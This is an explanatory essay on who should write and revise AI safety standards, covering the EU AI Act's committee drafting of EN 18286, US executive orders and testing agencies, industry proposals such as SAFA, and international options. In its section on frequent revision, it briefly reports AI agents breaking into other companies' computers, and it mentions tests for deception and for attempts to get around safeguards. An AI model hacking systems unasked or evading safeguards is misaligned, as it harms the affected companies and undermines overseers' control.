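# Who should write AI safety standards, and can standards bodies be made to revise them?

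## What AI safety standards are and how they become binding

AI safety standards are written specifications for testing AI models and deciding what must be in place before anyone releases or uses one. In older industries, private committees of experts write most standards, and firms follow them voluntarily until a law or contract requires them to. Authorship is more mixed in AI, where developers, standards committees and government agencies all draft rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

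HZN, Croatia's national standards body, gives the usual definition of a standard: a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the European Union's law on standard-setting, compliance with a standard is "not compulsory". World Trade Organization rules also treat standards as voluntary, unlike technical regulations, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022). AI policy uses the word more loosely, for company policies and for government tests that never went through a committee. In that wider sense, a standard is any written technical specification or procedure for common and repeated use, voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

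An evaluation standard sets out how to test a model and how to report the results. A deployment standard sets out what must be true of a model and its safeguards before release or use. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) has a rough example of each, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes both. For evaluation, national security agencies are to build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. For deployment, if a model reaches the threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first release to selected partners. The two standards depend on each other. If the benchmark understates what a model can do, the 30-day condition never applies to it.

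### The organisations involved

CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting standards for the EU's 2024 AI Act. ISO and IEC write standards for use worldwide, and in 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI work.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and guidelines. Its AI centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had completed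 more than 40 model assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Five leading developers had agreed to give it access to their models before release, but it still had no permanent basis in law.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. It was founded in 2023 and took its present name in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop shared safety practices.

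### Writing, testing and enforcing

These organisations do different jobs, and their names don't reliably indicate which. CAISSI has "standards" in its name, but four of the six tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page concern evaluations. Its role in standards is to help industry develop voluntary ones. It can test a model if its developer agrees, but it has no power to keep a model off the market.

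The EU mostly assigns the three jobs to different bodies. JTC 21 writes the standards, and Commission officials attend its meetings but don't draft. The provider of an AI system checks it against the requirements, or in some cases a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a national authority) does. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities then enforce the law. But the Commission both tests and enforces when a system falls under the AI Office's supervision and needs a third-party check. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes the Commission responsible for assessing these systems before they go on the market.

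Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the benchmark's standards and decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside has the position or the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, act as assessors, while the government keeps the final decision. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would require time and staff, but its objection is especially strong here because the benchmark is classified, so outside researchers cannot check it either. The government's wider testing framework is also hard to examine. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials had still not released the text a month after the White House finalised it in August 2026.

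Keeping the jobs of writing a standard, testing models against it and enforcing it separate helps most when something goes wrong. Suppose a dangerous model reaches the public. If the evaluator ran a good test badly, the remedy is a better evaluator. If the evaluator ran the test exactly as written and the model passed, the standard is at fault, and more inspections won't fix it. If the model failed but its developer released it anyway, the problem is enforcement.

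### Five degrees of legal force

A standard can bind a firm weakly or strongly, and the price of ignoring it varies accordingly.

**Voluntary use.** A standard is weakest when companies only promise to follow it. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes as voluntary and "morally binding". The signatories are to maintain internal monitoring teams, commission independent assessments and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. A company that lets these lapse faces no legal penalty, though it risks its reputation and perhaps a stricter law later. Companies can also lawfully refuse to sign. Meta declined in 2025 to join the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, citing "legal uncertainties", as ITPro's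 *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. The AI Act's own duties still apply to Meta, which has to show compliance in some other way.

A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. Governments do this on a large scale. EU procurement law directs public buyers to frame their technical specifications by reference to recognised standards where these exist. In the United States, NIST reports an agreement under which its AI centre helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. A supplier that ignores the condition loses the sale. If it accepts the condition but doesn't comply, it is in breach of contract, and the buyer can seek the remedies allowed by the contract and general law. The pressure to comply depends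 on how important the customer is to the supplier, so a developer with plenty of other buyers can turn down the contract.

In the EU, a standard can carry legal weight while remaining optional. When the European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI for a standard to support an EU law, they produce a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, authorities must presume that a firm following it meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, this **presumption of conformity** shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

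A firm may ignore the standard and interpret the law for itself, as Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) explain in their guide to standard-setting under the AI Act. It then loses the presumption of conformity, which can be a serious loss. For example, Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", but leaves open to whom it must be acceptable and how to judge this. A harmonised standard could supply a procedure, but a firm that goes without one must defend its own answer to the regulator.

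A respected standard may not match what the law requires. ISO/IEC 42001 helps companies organise their AI work, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system in the AI Act, and asked for a new European standard instead. The harmonised standards in preparation deal with high-risk systems. General-purpose models, including frontier models, are covered by the Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

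**Incorporation by reference.** An American agency can make a standard compulsory by naming it in a regulation instead of copying the text. A firm that ignores the standard then violates the regulation and faces its penalties. The Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2017) recommends this method as a way to rely on voluntary consensus standards and minimize government-written ones. The method saves public money and draws on expertise the agency may lack.

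Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), incorporation is "limited to the edition of the publication that is approved", and later revisions are not included. For example, a regulation might name the 2026 edition of a test for hacking ability. If the committee finds in 2027 that the test misses an important class of attack and issues a better edition, the 2026 edition remains the law until the agency amends its regulation. Until then, a developer that runs only the new test may be out of compliance. Updating the requirement therefore takes two steps, because the committee must revise the standard and the agency must amend the regulation.

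**Direct legal duty.** A legislature can also put the requirement in the statute itself. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate risks of large-scale harm, including cyber offence and loss of control. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require the provider to reduce a risk, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

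The AI Office will probably start by talking to a firm that falls short. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice, with formal powers in reserve. Even a direct legal duty leaves the methods open, because legislators wrote the AI Act in terms of outcomes and expected technical experts to supply the methods. Much of the law's practical content therefore comes from texts that firms are free to ignore, even where the law binds most strongly.

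### Why AI standards need frequent revision

Most product standards age slowly. Pouget and colleagues give the example of lead in food, where experts can set a limit in parts per million, a laboratory can check a sample, and people with no special knowledge can apply the rule for years. They doubt that the people writing the AI Act's standards can produce comparable numbers, because AI systems are too diverse and nobody has decades of experience with them.

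Tests become too easy over time. New models may all pass a benchmark that separated safe from dangerous models last year, and they may also have seen its questions during training. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST announced a platform in July 2026 that grades models on data reserved for the purpose. Reserved data makes it harder to prepare models for the test, but the questions can still become too easy.

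Models also change after release, whereas a toaster leaves the factory in more or less the condition in which the laboratory tested it. A developer can retain the same product name but retrain the model, connect it to new tools or relax its filters, and the test report then no longer describes the current version. Open-weight models are harder to keep track of because anyone can download their trained parameters. CAISSI assessed one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. Anyone with a copy can alter it without Z.ai or the evaluator necessarily finding out. A deployment standard for AI has to specify which changes call for a new test, and that list will also go out of date.

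New kinds of failure are the hardest to provide for. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' computers. NIST's centre had launched its initiative on agent standards only that February, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). A few weeks after the break-ins, the White House finalised its voluntary tests of models' hacking powers, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). But measuring how well a model can hack does not show whether an agent will hack without being asked. The September accord came closer to the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its signatories undertook to keep their tools from accessing technical systems "in unintended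 ways", a phrase that somebody still has to turn into a test.

Revision also has drawbacks, because firms need time to prepare for a new text. Pouget and colleagues would have liked the AI Act's standards to be ready about a year before the duties they support take effect, but the committee writing them, which has no power to make law, missed its deadline. Partly for that reason, EU legislators postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems inside products from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

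Anyone who sets up a system of AI standards therefore has to decide who writes them and who can force a change. The choice of author largely determines how a change can be forced. A developer can rewrite or weaken its own policy in an afternoon, and outsiders can object only in public. An agency can amend its own rules if it has staff who understand the models. A private committee has knowledge that the agency lacks, but the agency cannot order it to vote for a better text. Whoever delegates drafting to such a committee needs to decide beforehand what will happen when it refuses a change or runs late.

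## Deciding who should write the standards

Writing AI safety standards requires a value judgement about how much risk from a model the public should have to bear, and a technical judgement about how to assess that risk. Virologists and machine-learning engineers can make the technical judgement better than legislators can, but their training gives them no special right to decide how much risk everyone else must accept. The two judgements may therefore need different authors.

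Lawmakers often leave political and technical decisions to the same people. The EU's AI Act leaves open what risk counts as acceptable, so whoever drafts the technical standard has to make that political decision.

Public arguments also mix the two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". The commentator Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the practices Anthropic holds up as an example to the rest of the industry are "still woefully inadequate". Part of this disagreement is factual, since nobody knows how well today's safeguards will work on stronger models. But Amodei and Zvi could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough to justify a release.

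### A pass mark for help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are a hard case for this division because the harm could be enormous and nobody can measure it directly. An evaluator might give two groups of 100 people without specialist training the same harmless tasks, which experts have chosen to resemble steps in making a dangerous pathogen. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and the model. If 10 people succeed in the first group and 14 in the second, the model appears to raise the success rate by four percentage points.

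Suppose a legislature has decided to tolerate an increase of up to five points. Experts have done the technical work of choosing the tasks and grading the answers, and the model seems to pass.

With groups this small, though, chance could easily explain the result. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about 13. This model passes if the rule fails only models whose test shows an increase above five points, but it fails if the developer has to show that the increase is below five points. Choosing between these rules means weighing the risk of releasing a model that helps a mass murderer against the risk of holding back one that helps vaccine researchers, which statistics can't settle. A larger experiment could cut the margin of error from nine points to four, but it would take about 500 people in each group, which would be hard to fit into a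 30-day review.

The five-point limit also depends on estimates of how many people might attempt an attack, how many of them could do the laboratory work, and how many deaths a successful attack would cause. Experts can give ranges for these numbers, though probably wide ones. Because publishing the test's tasks could help attackers, most legislators would also be setting the limit without having read the test.

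The same division of work is possible in this case, but the public author has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt when a result is unclear, as well as setting the limit. The technical author has to report the uncertainty along with the score, and shouldn't be entirely free to change the test. If it replaced the tasks with ones too hard for either group, the measured effect of every model would shrink, and the standard would become laxer even though the five-point limit stayed the same. One safeguard is to run the old and new versions on the same models and publish the difference. Technical staff could then revise the test every few months, while the limit changed only by public decision.

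### Five possible authors

The table compares five candidates for the technical work, some of which could also make the value judgement. The entries are rough, and a well-designed law could improve several of them.

| Author | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Access to models | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consensus committee | Broad, but often thin on the newest models | Depends on who can afford to attend | Slow | None of its own | To its members, through published procedures |
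| Government agency | Limited by pay and staffing | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Fast for guidance, slow for binding rules | By agreement or by law | To the legislature and the courts |
| Competing licensed evaluators | Strong on testing | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Fast | By contract or as a licence condition | To the licensing agency |
| International body | Borrowed from member states | Strong towards any one company | Slowest | Depends on national governments | Indirect, through governments |
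| Developers acting together | Strongest | Weakest | Fast when they agree | Full | Mainly to their own boards and investors |

### Open consensus committees

A committee that anyone with a stake can join gives the best protection against a standard that suits only the people who wrote it. Members work through objections until they broadly agree, so a firm that loses an argument has still been heard and is more likely to use the standard. Developers also can't easily dismiss the standard as the work of rivals or of officials who don't understand the product.

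The main objection is delay, as when the EU committee missed its deadline. Members from outside the leading developers also have no access to unreleased models, so the people who know most about a new danger may work for the company whose product it would delay.

Drafting was only one cause of the delay to the AI Act's duties, however. National authorities weren't prepared and conformity assessments were incomplete, according to *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the AI company SambaNova. A vendor's opinion piece is weak evidence, but faster drafting alone may not have been enough to meet the original date. Committees also remain a good choice for material that ages slowly, such as definitions or the format of a test report, but a poor one for a benchmark that needs replacing every quarter.

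### A government agency

A government agency has the best claim to write a standard that decides whether a company may sell a product, because legislators can question its officials and courts can review its decisions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with cars, drugs and aircraft, and wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration. An agency or government-authorised private evaluators would run compulsory tests on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

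This arrangement nearly separates measurement from decisions about acceptable risk, because evaluators measure and the government decides. But the private evaluators would judge models "according to certain standards", and Amodei doesn't say who would write them. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, NIST would. In a September 2026 letter, a coalition also asked for the government to set the standards.

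Amodei himself raises the main objection to having the government write the standards, which is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks that because of these problems, legislation in 2023 or 2024 could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that focused on disclosure. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify binding rules, and he cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

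His reply is clearer about what government should regulate than about how officials would learn to test for it. An agency needs specialists and a lot of computing power. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that some people planning an industry standards body believe the government's AI centre lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. They have an interest in that conclusion, since it strengthens the case for their own organisation. But they would be right if a legislature gave an agency the job without the budget to do it.

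Government authorship doesn't guarantee accountability either. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details of the White House's voluntary testing framework on the day in August 2026 when it was to brief companies. It added that companies left out of the briefing could struggle to decide whether to take part. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials then went through the unpublished text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, so these companies knew more about the standard than the people it was supposed to protect. A statute could prevent this by requiring the agency to publish everything except test material that would help attackers. Amodei would also limit the power to block releases to his four areas, and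 he wants protection against political favouritism.

Australia has gone further towards a government model than the United States. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate compulsory standards for frontier AI companies. A new regulator would enforce them, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and respond to updated standards as the technology changed. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (Piper Alderman, 2026) points out that the government has not published draft legislation or a threshold for which companies the law would cover. It is too early to say who would choose the acceptable level of risk.

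### Competing licensed evaluators

An agency can also specify the result it wants and let private evaluators compete to find the best way of testing for it. Amodei mentions this option as "regulatory markets". An evaluator with a better method can start using it without persuading a committee, and win business by doing so.

Evaluators may also get closer access to the models than most officials do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. He suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable organisation. The team would check training processes as well as finished models and would report incidents. Amodei writes that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

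The weakness of licensing private evaluators is that a developer who can choose its evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one, and evaluators that need customers will have a reason to be lenient. Evaluators using different methods could also reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Supporters reply that the government can inspect evaluators and withdraw licences from careless ones. That could work, but only if the licensing agency can recognise a bad test. Licensing lets a government employ fewer experts, though it still needs some good ones. The government also needs to set the acceptable level of risk itself, or each evaluator will choose its own.

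### An international body

People anywhere can use a model soon after its release, and its failures can cross borders just as quickly. Having an international body write the standards could stop developers from moving to the country with the weakest rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favours a forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards and checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, he called for national and international standards, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A day earlier, 21 countries and the EU had asked for international oversight of frontier AI.

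Some people want binding international rules instead of a forum. Senator Bernie Sanders called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. For binding rules, countries would have to agree on penalties and inspectors, which is much harder than agreeing to meet.

Rival governments may refuse both. In September American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Governments that need months to set up a warning system are unlikely to agree soon on which models are too dangerous to release. Britain has a less ambitious plan to use its presidency of the G20, the group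 of large economies, to assemble a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham is due to outline the idea later in December. Such a coalition could move faster than the UN, but its rules would not bind countries that stayed out.

The best reply to these doubts is to start with measurement. Two governments can agree on how to run a test and still set their own limits on acceptable results. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that talks with China would cover ways to share methods of testing advanced systems. An international body could realistically begin by developing shared tests, which countries with few experts could then use.

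### Developers acting together

Developers have the models, the people who built them and the computers to run large tests. They also hear about new failures before anyone else, and they could agree on a new test one week and run it the next.

In the United States, AI companies already do much of the work of writing standards. Under the White House accord of September 2026, participating companies meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

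Officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set a timetable for the work, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. The companies are to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to put minimum internal standards in place for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before those standards are in place.

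The objection to developers writing the standards is that they have money at stake. A lenient pass mark lets them release their own models sooner, and an expensive testing requirement can keep smaller competitors out. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails. His complaint, as CNA quoted it, was about who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest too, but the conflict of interest he describes would exist even if every developer acted in good faith.

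Altman answers that developers need to coordinate so that they have enough time to work safely. That is a good reason for them to share tests and report failures to one another, but it doesn't show that they should choose the pass mark. A stronger reply would be to keep the industry's money and knowledge while giving outsiders a say in the decisions. Google DeepMind's co-founder proposed a body along those lines.

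### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind and is now its chair. He modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI body would also have federal oversight, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire first-rate researchers and pay for large-scale testing.

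The system would work in stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model that reaches the threshold counts as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer releases the weights. Less capable models from start-ups or universities are exempt.
2. Developers of frontier-class models voluntarily share them for review up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that bear on national security.
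3. Once the tests have proved reliable, they become compulsory. A frontier model must pass before its developer can deploy it in the American market.

The tests would cover dangerous knowledge, such as biology and hacking, and behaviour, such as signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis suggests updating them perhaps quarterly at first and replacing those that have become too easy. Developers would help write the early tests, and later the body would create its own and keep them secret. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

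The proposal deals well with expertise and speed. Quarterly updates would come far faster than a typical committee's, and secret tests would reduce the body's dependence on the companies it reviews. The voluntary stage would also let the body find mistakes in a test before a failed result can keep a product off the market.

Hassabis's proposal is weaker on who decides what risk is acceptable. He writes that technologists alone should not settle the economic and philosophical questions AI raises, such as what values people want to live by. Yet once the tests are compulsory, whoever sets the pass mark decides how much danger the American public must accept. Hassabis does not reserve that choice for Congress or a federal agency, although federal overseers could presumably object to it. The standards body would also decide which models it covers, because it would choose the benchmarks that make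 a model frontier-class. Amodei's threshold of training compute is cruder, but a legislature can write it into a statute, and outsiders can check compute more easily than a score on a secret test.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea but have so far failed to secure the federal oversight. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already discussing a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September 2026. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from the Hassabis proposal.

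The companies first wanted a partnership with the government. The White House considered one and drafted an executive order, which stalled. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes the breakdown to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The two explanations are compatible, since objections from such prominent executives could have led officials to withhold support. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources who spoke to The Information. The White House told the three companies to find consensus within the industry before it would get involved.

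On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without government oversight. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to Asianet Newsable, it would do the following:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
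- define how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The planners had not decided whether SAFA should also test models. This would add to the government's limited capacity, but an industry body would then both write the tests and run them. The planners also had not settled how to divide the work with the government's AI centre, and no one had explained what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards.

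SAFA's coverage was equally uncertain. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks for deciding whether a model was capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers, who would have little part in writing the standards. Gomez's objection is therefore stronger against SAFA than against the original proposal, which gave open-source representatives seats on the board and had federal officials supervise the whole body.

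As of early December 2026, SAFA still appears to be a plan. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. One news aggregator says it launched in October, but no company announcement or report from an established outlet appears to support this.

Some company representatives still hope for a later relationship with the government. SAFA would need one to complete Hassabis's plan, because a private body cannot make its tests compulsory for the whole American market. Amodei has also warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some coordination between developers is legally difficult without government support. The companies can start writing test methods and auditor qualifications now, but they would still need the government to prevent a release after a failed test.

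## Drafting standards by committee for the EU AI Act

The European Union has already left AI standards to an open committee. Its experience gives a fair idea of how long this takes and how much outsiders can find out about who writes the standards. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, first met in June 2021. In October 2026 its quality management standard, EN 18286, became the first to gain legal weight under the AI Act. The draft was called prEN 18286, since "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

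Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, which is the set of written procedures by which a company plans, checks and corrects its work. The October 2025 draft standard, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, has clauses on managing data, dealing with suppliers, handling changes to a system, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex matches the standard to the parts of the Act it aims to cover. The standard prescribes procedures and sets no score that a system has to reach, so it was probably easier to agree on than a standard for measuring bias.

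### From request to legal effect

Even so, EN 18286 took almost 41 months, and drafting accounted for about 29 of them.

| Step | Who decides | Time taken by EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission, with approval from EU governments' representatives | Adopted 22 May 2023 |
| Work item and draft | Experts in a JTC 21 working group | About 29 months, to 14 October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, which vote and send comments | 12 weeks, to 22 January 2026 |
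| Revision and formal vote | The working group revises, then the national bodies vote again | About 20 weeks, to 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | One month, to 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | European Commission | Three months, to 14 October 2026 |

The May 2023 request, M/593, set a deadline of 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC could have refused it, but Pouget and colleagues observe that standards organisations usually accept a request even when they doubt they can meet the deadline. The request came more than a year before the EU published the final Act, so the experts started work while the text of the law was still changing. In June 2025 the Commission amended the request, as M/613, to fit the final Act.

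JTC 21 divided the request into projects, called work items, and its working group 2 took on quality management. All the projects supporting the request had reached the drafting stage by September 2024. National standards bodies appoint volunteers to write the text, and CEN and CENELEC don't pay them. A draft moves on only if the volunteers agree unanimously or at least reach consensus.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials are registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

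Calling the Commission an "observer" may understate its influence. In their 2026 article *European standardization in flux*, the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has, by its own admission, interfered in exceptional ways, taking an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They rely partly on off-the-record conversations, which readers can't check. They warn that heavy steering could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. But a committee that hears the Commission's objections early is less likely to spend years on a text the Commission then rejects.

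Working group 2 agreed unanimously on its quality management draft on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. The draft then went out for public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. CEN has members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. These countries had 12 weeks to vote and send comments, and 17 partner organisations could also comment, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

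The draft failed, even though the people who wrote it had backed it unanimously. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that too few national members voted for it and that it also fell short when the votes were weighted by population. The enquiry brought in 1,288 comments.

The project editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the working group set aside five days in London in March 2026 for the disputed answers. The revised text went to a formal vote of the national bodies that closed on 11 June, and this time it passed. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July.

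The Commission makes the final decision after comparing the finished standard with the Act and its own request, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and different people should be able to repeat the tests. For AI, the Commission used its own staff for this work instead of outside consultants. It cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October 2026, so providers that follow the standard now have the presumption of conformity.

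### Company influence and the Ombudsman's inquiry

More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in JTC 21's plenary meeting in Stavanger, Norway, in May 2025, alongside more than 1,000 specialists from national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. These are large numbers for a standards committee, but they don't show whom the experts work for. Drafting is unpaid and takes years, which is much easier for a company that can assign an employee to it than for a small charity, and national committees typically charge a fee to take part.

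Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, published a study of company influence on the committee in January 2025, alongside the Commission's answers to the group's written questions. The group later complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and that Big Tech firms in particular were overrepresented.

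The group had trouble getting official records to test this claim. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of working group 2. The Commission said it didn't hold them. CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents on their own platform, which shows the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Their code of conduct also limits what participants may reveal about one another.

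JTC 21's own survey is some evidence against company dominance, though not much. In spring 2025, 146 of 195 eligible participants replied, and the European Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. But a quarter of those eligible didn't answer, and an "independent" might be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. A headcount is also weak evidence of who writes the text, since someone whose employer pays for three days of drafting a week will probably shape a standard more than someone who joins a monthly call.

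The Commission argues that industry should have a large role because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industrial expertise, and because companies are the main users of those specifications. The Commission also rejects the complainant's proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, where members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would keep out anyone employed by an AI provider. This is a good reason not to ban company staff, but it doesn't explain why their employers' names should stay private, since publishing a list of affiliations would exclude nobody.

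The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers and smaller firms in standard-setting. For work on standards in all fields, it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, the consumer group, and €366,000 to ETUC, the trade union confederation. Small Business Standards, which also receives EU money, chairs working group 2, which drafted EN 18286. All three have had representatives in JTC 21, but they report that even with the grants, long procedures and the cost of taking part make it hard to contribute.

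The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in 2025. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, and that the ruling doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. If the Commission is right, the public's strongest right to see a standard begins only when it is too late to change the first edition.

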